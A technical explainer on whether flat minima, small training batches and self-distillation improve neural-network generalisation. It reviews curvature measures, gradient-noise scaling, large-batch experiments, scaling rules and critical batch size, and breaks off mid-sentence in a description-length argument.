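# Flat minima, small batches and self-distillation: how each is thought to improve generalisation, and the evidence

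## Loss surfaces, curvature, batches and distillation: the basics

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, and training searches for weights that make its predictions match a set of examples. Generalisation is how well the trained network does on examples outside that set. Modern networks usually have enough weights to match their training examples almost perfectly in many different ways, and networks that match them equally well can still differ on new data. Researchers have attributed better generalisation to ending training where the loss surface is flat, training on small random batches of examples, and retraining a network on its own predictions, which is called self-distillation.

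### Training loss, test error and the many perfect fits

The loss ℓᵢ(w) measures how badly a network with weights w misses on training example i. For classification the usual choice is cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Training lowers the average over all N examples,

L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(w),

and the loss surface is the graph of L over the space of possible weights. Test error is the share of wrong answers on examples held out of training. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data; Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization*, measure it as the difference between test loss and training loss. The literature does not use the phrase consistently. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in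 *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, mean by it the difference in test accuracy between networks trained with small and with large batches, for which "large-batch gap" is a less confusing name.

When a network has far more weights than data points, many weight settings can fit the same data, mainly because each data point adds only one equation and there are too few equations to determine the weights. For example, take a straight line y = a + bx and a single data point, x = 1, y = 1. Every pair of weights with a + b = 1 fits that point exactly. At x = 2, these fits predict 1 + b, which could be any number.

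Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved a version of this for networks with one numerical output, smooth activation functions and a squared-error loss. If a network has p weights and N training examples, with p larger than N, the weight settings with zero loss form a smooth surface of p − N dimensions, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. Cooper also showed that this surface is not empty for a plain feedforward network with a suitable activation function and at least N units in its last hidden layer. For example, such a network with a million weights and 50,000 training examples would have a 950,000-dimensional set of perfect fits.

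Weight settings that fit the training data perfectly can differ in how well they classify new data. *Do highly over-parameterized neural networks generalize since bad solutions are rare?* (2022) reports an experiment without gradient-based training. Weights were drawn at random until one setting classified a small training set without error. That setting was then tested on 10,000 examples, and the process was repeated with a fresh training set. With 30 training examples, more than three quarters of the settings had a test error below 0.2, and the rest did worse.

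### The gradient step and its noise

The gradient ∇L is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent moves the weights a small distance the opposite way, again and again. Computing ∇L exactly takes a pass over the whole training set, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which draws a random batch of B examples and averages their gradients:

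wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · (1/B) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(wₜ), with the sum over the examples in the batch.

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step, and B is the batch size. Keskar and colleagues gave 32 to 512 as the typical range for B in 2016.

The batch gradient equals the full gradient on average over the random draw, and its deviation from the full gradient on any one draw is the gradient noise. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) sets out how to calculate the size of this noise. The gradient of one randomly chosen example is ∇L + z, where z has mean zero and covariance Σ, so the noise in the gradient of a batch of B examples is the average of B draws of z. If the draws are independent, their sum has covariance BΣ, and dividing the sum by B divides its covariance by B², which leaves Σ/B. The variance of the noise therefore falls as 1/B and its typical size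 as 1/√B, so a batch four times as large halves the typical size of the noise.

Training programs usually draw the examples in a batch without replacement, which changes the result slightly. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026), in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give the exact covariance of the batch gradient for a fixed training set as (1/B)(1 − B/N)S, where S is the covariance of the per-example gradients across that set. The factor (1 − B/N) is close to 1 for small batches and zero at B = N, when the batch is the whole training set. With 50,000 examples, going from a batch of 256 to one of 5,000 cuts the variance about 22-fold and the typical size of the noise about 4.6-fold.

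Everything in front of S is a plain number, so at a given point on the loss surface the batch size changes the size of the noise but not its shape, meaning the relative amounts of noise in different directions. If training with small batches ends at a different point at the same learning rate, the cause must be the size of the noise or the number of steps, because a smaller batch means more steps in each pass over the data.

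### Curvature: the Hessian, its largest eigenvalue and its trace

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for a small shift δ of the weights the Hessian fixes the rise in loss, to a good approximation:

rise ≈ ½ δᵀHδ.

With a single weight, a small shift away from a minimum raises the loss by about half the curvature times the square of the shift. Suppose two minima have zero loss, one with curvature 1 and the other with curvature 100. A shift of 0.1 raises the loss at the first by ½ × 1 × 0.01 = 0.005, and at the second by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. A cross-entropy loss of 0.005 on an example corresponds to a probability of 0.995 on the correct label, and a loss of 0.5 to a probability of about 0.61.

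A network with p weights has p perpendicular principal directions at each point, and the eigenvalues of the Hessian are the curvatures along them. The literature often summarises these curvatures by the largest eigenvalue or the trace. The largest eigenvalue, λmax, is the curvature in the steepest direction, and a shift of length r in that direction raises the loss by ½λmax r². The trace is the sum of all the curvatures. If every weight receives independent noise of variance σ², the loss rises on average by ½σ² times the trace. The two measures can rank minima differently. A minimum with curvatures of 100, 1 and 1 has a higher λmax than one with curvatures of 40, 40 and 40 (100 against 40), but a lower trace (102 against 120). "Sharpness" can refer to either measure, or to any other measure of how much the loss rises when the weights move, and "flatness" means low sharpness.

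At a perfect fit, most of the curvatures are zero. Cooper showed that under mild conditions the Hessian there has N positive eigenvalues and p − N zeros, one for each direction along the surface of perfect fits. The smallest example is a straight line fitted to one point. Its squared-error loss, (a + b − 1)², has curvatures of 4 and 0 at every perfect fit, so flatness gives no reason to prefer one of these lines to another. The curvatures are also the same at every perfect fit for any other model that is linear in its weights and trained on squared error. Flatness could be related to test error in a deep network only because the curvature there varies from one perfect fit to the next.

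The term "flat minima" goes back to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who used it in a 1994 conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, and then in the standard reference, *Flat Minima* (1997). They meant a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant, so their definition concerns the size of a region rather than second derivatives at a point. In the conference paper, they made this computable by fixing a tolerable error and looking for the largest box, centred on the current weights, inside which the error stays tolerable. In the example above, with a tolerance of 0.005, the box extends 0.1 to either side of the minimum with curvature 1 and only 0.01 to either side of the one with curvature 100. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber preferred wide boxes because weights inside them need fewer bits to write down.

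### The Fisher information matrix

The Hessian of a large network is expensive to compute, and many studies work with the Fisher information matrix in its place. To build it, take a training input x, draw a label ŷ at random according to the probabilities that the model itself assigns, and compute the gradient g of the loss for that pair. Then average the outer product of this gradient with itself over inputs and drawn labels:

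F = E[g gᵀ].

Computing F does not require the true labels. The trace of F is the average squared length of these gradients, so it takes little enough compute to monitor during training.

The Fisher information is computed from first derivatives, but it can equal the curvature of the loss, as in a classifier with one weight, w. Let the model assign label 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). The derivative of the cross-entropy loss is p − 1 if the label is 1 and p if it is 0. The Fisher information is the average squared derivative over labels drawn from the model, p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). The second derivative of the loss, the Hessian, is also p(1 − p), whichever label is correct. At p = 0.9, both are 0.09. If the true label is 1 and is used instead of a drawn label, the squared derivative is 0.01, a ninth of the curvature.

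Thomas and colleagues state two conditions, either of which makes F equal H. One is that the second derivatives of the loss do not depend on the label, as in this example and in linear regression. The other is that the model's probabilities match the distribution of the data exactly. Deep networks generally fail to meet the first condition because their outputs are curved functions of the weights. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, show that for the usual losses the Hessian is the sum of the Fisher matrix and a second term, in which the curvature of the network's outputs is multiplied by the size of the prediction errors. This second term shrinks as the fit improves and vanishes at a perfect fit.

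For cross-entropy with fixed labels, however, a perfect fit means a probability of exactly 1 on every correct label. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, point out that a network approaches this only as its weights grow without limit, so no network with finite weights meets the condition exactly. The approximation can still be good. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2021), in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, found the traces of the two matrices roughly equal throughout training on image classification, consistent with the findings of Thomas and colleagues.

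Many papers compute the Fisher matrix with the true labels instead of the drawn ones and call the result the "empirical Fisher", which causes a good deal of confusion. Kunstner and colleagues argue that this third matrix does not in general capture curvature. Near a minimum, the empirical Fisher divided by B is the covariance of the gradient noise. Thomas and colleagues show how it differs from the other two matrices using least-squares estimation of a mean. In that problem, the Hessian and the Fisher matrix are both the identity, whatever the data, while the empirical Fisher equals the covariance of the data, and collecting more data does not bring it any closer to the identity. The shared name "Fisher" is therefore not enough to show that gradient noise follows curvature.

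### Teacher, student and temperature

Distillation began as a way of compressing networks. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network, the student, to reproduce the predicted probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. In their test on handwritten digits, a student with two hidden layers of 800 units made 146 errors when trained on the labels alone and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's predictions, compared with the teacher's 67. They argue that the probabilities of the wrong answers carry information that a label lacks. For example, a network is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot.

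These small probabilities have little effect on the loss unless something enlarges them, and that is the job of the temperature T. A classifier computes a score zᵢ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Ordinary predictions use a temperature of T = 1. A higher temperature "softens" the probabilities, making them more even. In an example from *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015), a temperature of 3 changes a prediction of (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) to (0.64, 0.22, 0.14).

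In self-distillation, teacher and student have the same architecture, so nothing gets smaller. The student usually minimises a mixture of two terms,

(1 − ξ) · CE(true label, student) + ξ · T² · KL(teacher at T, student at T),

where CE is the cross-entropy and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's softened probabilities are from the teacher's. The mixing weight ξ is the share that goes to the teacher; Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, write the same loss with α = 1 − ξ on the true labels. The factor T² keeps the balance between the terms steady. The gradient of the softened term with respect to a score is the difference between the student's and the teacher's probabilities divided by T, and at high temperatures that difference itself shrinks roughly as 1/T, so the gradient falls as 1/T². The procedure can also run for several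 rounds, with each student serving as the next teacher.

Students trained this way often beat their teachers on test data. Pham and colleagues note that this is odd because the student has the same training examples and capacity as the teacher, and essentially the same training algorithm.

### Three separate claims

The research on these subjects comes down to three claims:

1. Small batches lead to flat minima.
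2. Flat minima generalise: among networks that fit their training data equally well, the flatter ones have the lower test error.
3. Self-distillation regularises: retraining on a teacher's predictions keeps the fitted function from following accidents of the training data.

Keskar and colleagues combined the claims about batches and flatness to explain the large-batch gap, and the literature often treats these claims together, but each can be true without the others. Jastrzębski and colleagues take it as established that small batches and large learning rates steer training towards lower curvature, but they call it "hotly debated" whether this explains the better test results. Small batches might lower curvature and test error through separate mechanisms. Flatness might also improve generalisation even if batch size did not affect it, since a training method can penalise curvature directly.

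Pham and colleagues report that self-distilled students end up in flatter minima than their teachers, and they credit the students' better generalisation to this. But self-distillation can also act as a regulariser without reaching a flatter minimum. In linear regression with a fixed penalty on large coefficients, the loss has the same curvature at every setting of the weights, yet retraining the model on its own predictions still changes the coefficients.

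## The test-accuracy loss from large batches

The idea that networks trained with small batches generalise better because they end in flat minima owes much to 2016 experiments by Keskar and colleagues, which addressed a practical problem. Engineers can finish training sooner by splitting larger batches among more processors, but practitioners had noticed that networks trained with large batches did worse on test data.

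A large batch could lower test accuracy by slowing optimisation, so that the network fits its training data less well by the time training stops. It could also worsen generalisation, so that a network with the same training loss makes more mistakes on new data. The simplest way to separate these explanations is to compare the training losses of networks trained with large and small batches.

### The 2016 experiments

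Keskar and colleagues trained six networks on standard classification tasks: handwritten digits (MNIST), speech sounds (TIMIT), and small colour photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Two networks were fully connected and four were convolutional, which scan an image with small filters. Small batches had 256 examples, and large batches had 10% of the training set, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR. They used Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts each weight's step to the typical size of its recent gradients. They trained each configuration five times from different random starting weights, until the training loss stopped improving. The table gives the means, and sharpness is defined below.

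| Network | Data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, fully connected | MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| F2, fully connected | TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| C1, shallow convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| C2, deep convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
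| C3, shallow convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| C4, deep convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

Large batches lowered test accuracy by between 0.22 points (F1) and 5.27 points (C4). Slow optimisation explains little of this loss, because training accuracy was close to 100% with both batch sizes. C4 fitted its training data slightly better with large batches (99.57% against 99.10%). The speech network F2, however, reached a training accuracy of 98.35% with large batches and 99.99% with small ones, so a poorer fit could account for some of its 4.57-point loss in test accuracy. Stopping training earlier would not have helped, since test accuracy did not peak and then decline.

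Instead of computing the Hessian, Keskar and colleagues searched a small box around the final weights for the point with the highest training loss. They defined sharpness as

100 × [max L(w + δ) − L(w)] / [1 + L(w)], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε(|wᵢ| + 1) for every weight i.

The values in the table use ε = 0.001, which lets a weight of 0 move by 0.001 and a weight of 1 by 0.002. If the loss at the minimum is close to zero, the C1 values mean that the loss can rise inside the box to about 0.29 for the small-batch minimum and about 7.07 for the large-batch minimum. On a single example, a loss of 0.29 corresponds to a probability of about 0.75 on the correct label, and a loss of 7.07 to a probability below 0.001.

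The search ran for only ten iterations, so the true maxima may be higher. Searching random 100-dimensional slices of weight space gave lower values but the same ordering (for C1, 2.18 with small batches and 137.25 with large ones). Around the large-batch minima, the loss rose steeply only within a small subspace, for example 5% of the whole space, and was fairly flat in most other directions.

Keskar and colleagues also tested whether large-batch training does better when it starts from weights trained with small batches. They trained a network for 100 epochs (passes over the training data) with batches of 256 and saved the weights after each epoch. They then trained from each of these 100 points for another 100 epochs with large batches. Runs from the first few points still ended at sharp minima and gained nothing in test accuracy, but runs from later points ended at flatter minima and did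 better on test data. They also found that small-batch training ended 3 to 10 times as far from the starting weights as large-batch training. They proposed that noise pushes small-batch training out of sharp regions early on, while large-batch training settles near where it began.

### Correlation and cause

In all six networks, large batches were correlated with higher sharpness and lower test accuracy. Keskar and colleagues concluded that test accuracy was lower because large-batch training tends to converge to sharp minima. But changing the batch size also changed the noise in each step, the number of steps and how far the weights moved, and any of these could affect test accuracy without involving sharpness. Rescaling a network's weights can also change this kind of sharpness without changing the function the network computes.

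Larger increases in sharpness also did not consistently come with larger losses in accuracy. Sharpness rose about 167-fold in F1, which lost 0.22 points of test accuracy, and about ninefold in C3, which lost 3.13 points. Comparisons between different networks and tasks are weak evidence, but there is a similar mismatch within single networks. When Keskar and colleagues increased the batch size step by step, test accuracy fell sharply beyond about 500 examples for C1 and 15,000 for F2. The rise in sharpness slowed around the same thresholds.

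The results of their attempts to repair large-batch training are even harder to reconcile with the causal claim. In one attempt, they trained the convolutional networks on randomly flipped, rotated and shifted versions of the images. With this augmentation for both batch sizes, large-batch C1 and C3 remained 1.13 and 1.52 points behind in mean test accuracy, but large batches did better than small ones on C2 (90.26% against 89.82%) and C4 (65.88% against 63.05%). Yet the large-batch minima were still sharp, with sharpness values of 468.65 for C2 and 271.06 for C4, far above every small-batch value in the table.

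C2's lead of 0.44 points is well within the ±1.15 spread between its runs. C4's lead is much larger than the spread, but its small-batch baseline looks odd because augmentation barely changed its accuracy (63.08% before, 63.05% after), yet raised small-batch C3's by about five points on the same data. Keskar and colleagues also did not report sharpness values for the augmented small-batch networks, saying only that they were similar to the earlier results.

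Another attempted repair, "conservative training", gets less attention but is at least as hard to reconcile with the sharpness explanation. For each batch, the optimiser took three Adam steps on the batch's loss plus a penalty for moving far from the current weights. Large-batch C4 rose from 57.81% to 62.51%, closing almost nine tenths of its gap with small-batch training, while its sharpness fell only from 421.84 to 354.94. Large-batch F2 rose from 59.45% to 61.94%, even though its sharpness tripled from 310.64 to 928.40. Sharpness, on this measure, therefore seems unlikely to have been what held F2 back. A simpler possibility is that three steps per batch helped because the large-batch runs had been taking too few steps.

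### Too few steps

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) made that case in detail in *Train longer, generalize better*. With 50,000 training images, a batch of 128 gives about 390 steps per epoch and a batch of 4,096 gives about 12. Runs compared at an equal number of epochs therefore differ in the number of steps as well as in batch size.

Hoffer and colleagues found that the distance from the starting weights grew roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, whatever the batch size. In a random walk on flat ground, distance would grow much faster, as the square root of the number of steps. Logarithmic growth is typical of a particle wandering over a rough random landscape. The farther the particle goes, the higher the barriers it has to cross, and the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height, so reaching a distance d takes on the order of eᵈ steps. This argument is compatible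 with the flatness account. Hoffer and colleagues assumed that wide minima generalise better and added that a network's weights must move far from their starting values to reach one.

"Train longer, generalize better" (Hoffer et al., 2017) tested three changes to the training recipe. The simplest was a higher learning rate. The random part of an SGD step has a covariance of roughly η²Σ/B, where η is the learning rate, Σ is the covariance of the per-example gradients and B is the batch size. This stays constant if η grows as the square root of B, so raising the batch size from 128 to 4,096, a factor of 32, requires a learning rate about 5.7 times higher.

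They also changed batch normalisation, a common technique that standardises the signals inside a network using their mean and variance over the current batch. These statistics are less noisy in a large batch. "Ghost batch normalisation" computes them over small groups within the large batch, here of 128 examples each, so that normalisation works as it would in small-batch training.

Finally, they multiplied the number of epochs by the ratio of the batch sizes, so that large-batch runs took as many steps as small-batch ones. The table shows validation accuracy as they added each of these changes in turn. The small batch was 256 for the wide ResNet and 128 for the other networks, and the large batch was always 4,096.

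| Network and data | Small batch | Large batch | + higher learning rate | + ghost normalisation | + longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, MNIST | 98.27% | 97.05% | 97.55% | 97.60% | 98.53% |
| C1, CIFAR-10 | 87.80% | 83.95% | 86.15% | 86.40% | 88.20% |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.10% | 88.60% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
| C3, CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.50% | 63.20% |
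| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

With all three changes, five of the six networks beat their small-batch baselines, and the wide ResNet finished 0.13 points behind. Large batches therefore do not have to generalise worse. But the experiment does not show that noise is unimportant, because the learning-rate rule and ghost normalisation both put back noise that the large batch had removed. Later experiments tested this more directly by matching small-batch accuracy while using the whole training set in every step. The three changes also save no computation, since each step processes up to 32 times as many examples. The small-batch baselines did not get the extra passes over the data that the large-batch runs did.

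Hoffer and colleagues noticed that networks kept benefiting from more steps at a high learning rate even after the validation error had levelled off. The benefit appeared later, when they lowered the learning rate and the validation error dropped sharply. This matters for the 2016 comparison, where training ran until the loss stopped improving, because a network may still gain from more steps after that point. The number of steps can thus affect generalisation as well as how well the network fits its training data.

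### Linear scaling and warm-up

In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) matched small-batch accuracy with large batches, without extra epochs. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. With a batch of 256, training took 29 hours on 8 graphics processors. With a batch of 8,192, it took one hour on 256 processors and reached the same accuracy.

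Their main rule was to multiply the learning rate by k whenever the batch size is multiplied by k, so going from a batch size of 256 to 8,192 multiplies the learning rate by 32. The reason comes from comparing k small steps with one large step on the same examples. With a learning rate of η, the small steps move the weights by η times the sum of k batch gradients, each computed at slightly different weights. The large step moves them by its own learning rate times the average of k gradients, all computed at the starting weights. If the gradient barely changes over the k small steps, the two moves agree only when the large step's learning rate is kη.

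The assumption fails at the start of training, when the network changes quickly. Goyal and colleagues therefore used a warm-up, raising the learning rate in equal increments from η to kη over the first five epochs. Holding it at η for five epochs and then jumping to kη worked less well, because the jump could make the training error spike. They also computed batch normalisation statistics over 32 images per processor, whatever the total batch size, much as ghost normalisation does.

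With this recipe, the small-batch and large-batch runs had closely matching training curves and final accuracies. Goyal and colleagues concluded that on ImageNet the main problem with large batches was difficult optimisation, not poor generalisation. In Keskar and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, most of the networks fitted their training data equally well with small and large batches but still differed in test accuracy.

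The linear rule suits training for a fixed number of epochs, while Hoffer and colleagues' square-root rule suits a fixed number of steps. When the batch is k times larger, linear scaling multiplies the noise covariance of each step by k, but the same number of epochs contains k times fewer steps, so the total noise stays about the same. Square-root scaling leaves the noise of each step unchanged, so the total stays the same only if the number of steps does too. This does not settle which rule works better in practice, and Hoffer and colleagues found linear scaling less effective on CIFAR-10.

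Linear scaling also works only up to a certain batch size. Goyal and colleagues saw accuracy degrade rapidly beyond a batch of about 8,000. *ImageNet Training in Minutes* (2017) reports the same limit of 8,192 for ResNet-50 but only 1,024 for AlexNet, an older network. *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017) identifies instability at high learning rates as the main obstacle and reports that AlexNet's training diverged beyond a batch of about 2,000. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (He, Xue and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence from Masters and Luschi that the range of learning rates that allow stable training narrows as the batch grows. If so, an experiment that tries only a few learning rates is more likely to miss the good ones for large batches and make large batches look worse than they are.

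### Tuning each batch size separately

Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, dealt with this problem by tuning the learning rate, its schedule and the momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) separately for each batch size. They trained 168,160 models on 35 workloads, each a combination of a data set, a network and a training algorithm. The workloads covered seven data sets, six families of network and three algorithms.

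Shallue and colleagues found no evidence that larger batches worsen test performance. They think differences in tuning and compute budgets explain much of the earlier disagreement. Large batches get fewer steps when the number of epochs is fixed, and more passes over the data when the number of steps is fixed. The best settings also followed no simple rule across workloads in their experiments, so linear scaling cannot replace tuning.

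This is the strongest evidence that some training recipe can close the large-batch gap. It is compatible with the original measurements, because a gap can exist under one recipe and disappear under another. Shallue and colleagues add that extra regularisation may become important at larger batch sizes. If so, small batches may have been providing some of that regularisation.

### Critical batch size

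Shallue and colleagues mainly measured how many steps a network needs to reach a given test error. As the batch size grew, the number of steps first fell in proportion, then more slowly, and finally stopped falling. The critical batch size is roughly where returns start to diminish.

A short calculation shows where this pattern comes from. Let g be the full gradient at the current weights, H the Hessian and Σ the covariance of the per-example gradients. To a good approximation, an SGD step lowers the loss on average by

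η|g|² − ½η²[gᵀHg + tr(HΣ)/B].

The positive term is the gain from moving downhill, and the subtracted term is the cost of overshooting. Part of that cost comes from gradient noise and shrinks as the batch grows. With the best learning rate for each batch size, the average gain is

Δ = Δmax / (1 + B_c/B), where B_c = tr(HΣ)/(gᵀHg)

and Δmax is the gain from a step without noise. When B is far below B_c, doubling the batch almost doubles the progress per step, so training needs about half as many steps and the total computation hardly changes. If B_c is 8,000, a batch of 8,000 achieves 50% of the maximum progress per step and a batch of 64,000 achieves 89%, which is eight times the computation for 1.8 times the progress. The best learning rate follows the same curve. It rises in proportion to B at first and then levels off, which may be part of the reason that linear scaling works up to a point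 and then fails.

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish et al., 2018) showed that a simple statistic, the gradient noise scale, predicts the largest useful batch size in many domains. That size ranged from tens of thousands of examples on ImageNet to millions for agents that play the video game Dota 2. According to *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (2019), the Adam optimiser has a much larger critical batch size than SGD.

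The critical batch size is about the speed of optimisation. Training with a batch size far above it on a fixed amount of data gives a worse model because it allows too few steps, even if large batches don't lead to a worse kind of minimum.

### Language models

Training a large language model usually makes a single pass over a huge collection of text, so almost every batch is new to the model. The training loss therefore measures performance on unseen text, and there is almost no generalisation gap. If two batch sizes give different validation losses after the same amount of text, the difference comes from optimisation.

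Many practitioners believed that small batches made language-model training unstable. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, tested batches from 1 to 4,096 sequences on a model with 30 million parameters, searching over the settings of four optimisers. Every optimiser did best at the smallest batch size. Training with small batches was also much less sensitive to poorly chosen settings than training with large ones.

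Marek and colleagues traced the supposed instability largely to a setting of Adam called β₂. Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients, and β₂ is the share of the old average that survives each step. At the common value of 0.95, a gradient's contribution halves after about 13.5 steps. That is about 6,900 sequences with a batch of 512 but only 13 or 14 sequences with a batch of 1, which makes the average very erratic. To keep the half-life fixed in terms of text, a change of batch size from B to B* requires

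β₂* = β₂^(B*/B).

Rescaling β₂ for a batch size of 1 instead of 512 raises it from 0.95 to about 0.9999. Marek and colleagues repeated a 2024 experiment in which batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than batches of 128 and 256. With β₂ rescaled and no other tuning, the small batches did as well as the large ones. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, Adam with a batch size of 1 beat a standard recipe with a batch size of 512, although the standard recipe used default settings. When they tuned the learning rate for both batch sizes on a model with 124 million parameters, the two performed equally well.

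In the image experiments, incomplete tuning had made large batches look worse than they were. Here it did the same to small batches.

Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, compared runs with equal amounts of text and runs with equal numbers of steps to distinguish slow convergence from outright failure. At equal amounts of text, SGD with momentum got steadily worse as the batch grew, but with enough additional steps it could match or even beat Adam. They concluded that SGD is merely slow with large batches and that its critical batch size for language models is close to 1. Adam improved with larger batches up to a point. Marek and colleagues' results suggest that Srećković and colleagues may have put their small-batch Adam runs at a disadvantage by keeping β₂ at 0.95 throughout.

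Small batches leave large clusters partly idle. Marek and colleagues recommend the smallest batch that keeps the hardware running at full speed. For a frontier model, that batch can still be many millions of tokens (word fragments).

Another option is to increase the batch size during training. Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, found that the variance of the gradient noise grows as the weights move away from their starting point. They designed a schedule that starts with a small batch and enlarges it to offset this growth. The table gives their validation losses after training on equal amounts of text, averaged over three runs.

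| Parameters | Small batch | Large batch | Growing batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.461 (batch of 32) | 3.514 (batch of 512) | 3.435 |
| 600 million | 2.919 (batch of 32) | 2.871 (batch of 512) | 2.848 |
| 1 billion | 2.685 (batch of 64) | 2.670 (batch of 2,048) | 2.633 |

The growing batch did best at every model size and took less than a tenth as many steps as the small batch. The small batch beat the large one only for the smallest model. Fazla and colleagues think their set-up favours small batches, because they tuned the learning rate only for small batches and derived the other rates from that one. But they too used a β₂ of 0.95 for every batch size. If that value suits a batch of 512, Marek and colleagues' rule gives about 0.997 for a batch of 32. The comparison between the two fixed batch sizes is therefore less reliable than the finding that the growing batch beats the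 large one.

### Repeated passes over the same images

Fazla and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on the image data sets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, so the network saw each example many times. They compared batches of 64 and 512 with a batch that grew during training. On both data sets, the batch of 64 ended with the highest training loss and the lowest test loss. Its training loss on CIFAR-100 was 0.0022, against 0.0015 for the batch of 512. Because the batch of 512 fitted the training data better, slow optimisation cannot explain its worse test loss.

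On ImageNet, by contrast, the larger batch did better. After 90 epochs, the test loss was 0.9141 with a batch of 1,024 and 0.9260 with a batch of 128. Fazla and colleagues suggest that the larger data set keeps training and test losses close together, so better optimisation also lowers the loss on new images. On CIFAR, the networks fit their training data almost perfectly, and their test performance depends on which of the many near-perfect fits they reach. This would also help to explain why Goyal and colleagues found mainly an optimisation problem on ImageNet, while Keskar and colleagues found a generalisation problem on smaller data sets.

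The CIFAR result does not overturn the findings of Hoffer and Shallue and their colleagues. The large-batch run took only about an eighth as many steps as the small-batch run, and its learning rate was scaled linearly, not tuned separately. Test loss can also rise while test accuracy stays the same, because a network that fits its training data more closely tends to be more confident, and confident mistakes raise the loss. Fazla and colleagues attribute the small batch's advantage to the regularising effect of its noise, citing the 2016 paper, but a comparison of losses cannot show whether flatness played any part.

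## Why a flat minimum might generalise better

Flatness is how little the training loss changes when the weights move, whereas generalisation depends on how much the loss changes when the same weights are used on new data. Any argument that flat minima generalise better has to explain why a loss that is insensitive to changes in the weights would also be insensitive to changes in the data.

### A shifted loss surface

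Keskar and colleagues illustrated the simplest argument with a sketch in their 2016 paper. The test loss surface should resemble the training loss surface but not match it exactly, because the training set is only a sample. If the test surface is the training surface shifted sideways by s, the trained weights lie a distance s from the test minimum, and the test loss exceeds its lowest value by about ½ sᵀHs, where H is the Hessian of the loss at the minimum. The same shift therefore raises the test loss more at a sharper minimum.

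The weak step is the assumption that both minima shift by the same amount. Take one direction with curvature h, and let v be the variance of the per-example gradients along it. At the best weights for new data, the average training gradient is not exactly zero but varies from sample to sample with variance v/N. Training removes this gradient by moving a distance equal to the gradient divided by h, so the shift has variance v/(Nh²). The average rise in test loss is

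½h · v/(Nh²) = v/(2Nh).

If the model's probabilities match the distribution of the data, v equals h, for the same reason that the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian. The rise is then 1/(2N), whatever the curvature. A given shift raises the loss more in a steeper valley, but the data also fix the valley's position more precisely, so the typical shift is smaller. With 10,000 examples, the typical shift is 0.01 at a curvature of 1 and 0.001 at a curvature of 100, and both raise the loss by 0.00005.

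Real networks rarely match the data distribution, so v and h can differ and flatness might still matter. But the sketch alone is no reason to expect that it does. The sketch also depends on the assumption that a good test minimum lies nearby, which is false for a network that has memorised its training set.

### Fewer bits to describe

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that weights at a flat minimum need less precision. To keep the rise in loss below a tolerance ε, the error in a direction with curvature h must stay below √(2ε/h). Raising the curvature from 1 to 100 makes the permitted error ten times smaller, which requires log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 extra bits. The number of bits needed in each direction grows as ½ log₂ h, so the total depends on the sum of the logarithms of the curvatures, not on λmax or the trace. Compared with a minimum with curvatures (1, 1, 1), one with (100, 1, 1) needs 3.3 extra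 bits and one with (40, 40, 40) needs 8.0.

Short descriptions help because there are few of them. A bad network can do well on N random examples by luck, but the chance of this falls exponentially with N, and at most 2ᴷ networks have a description of K bits. If the code is fixed before anyone sees the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ every one of these networks satisfies

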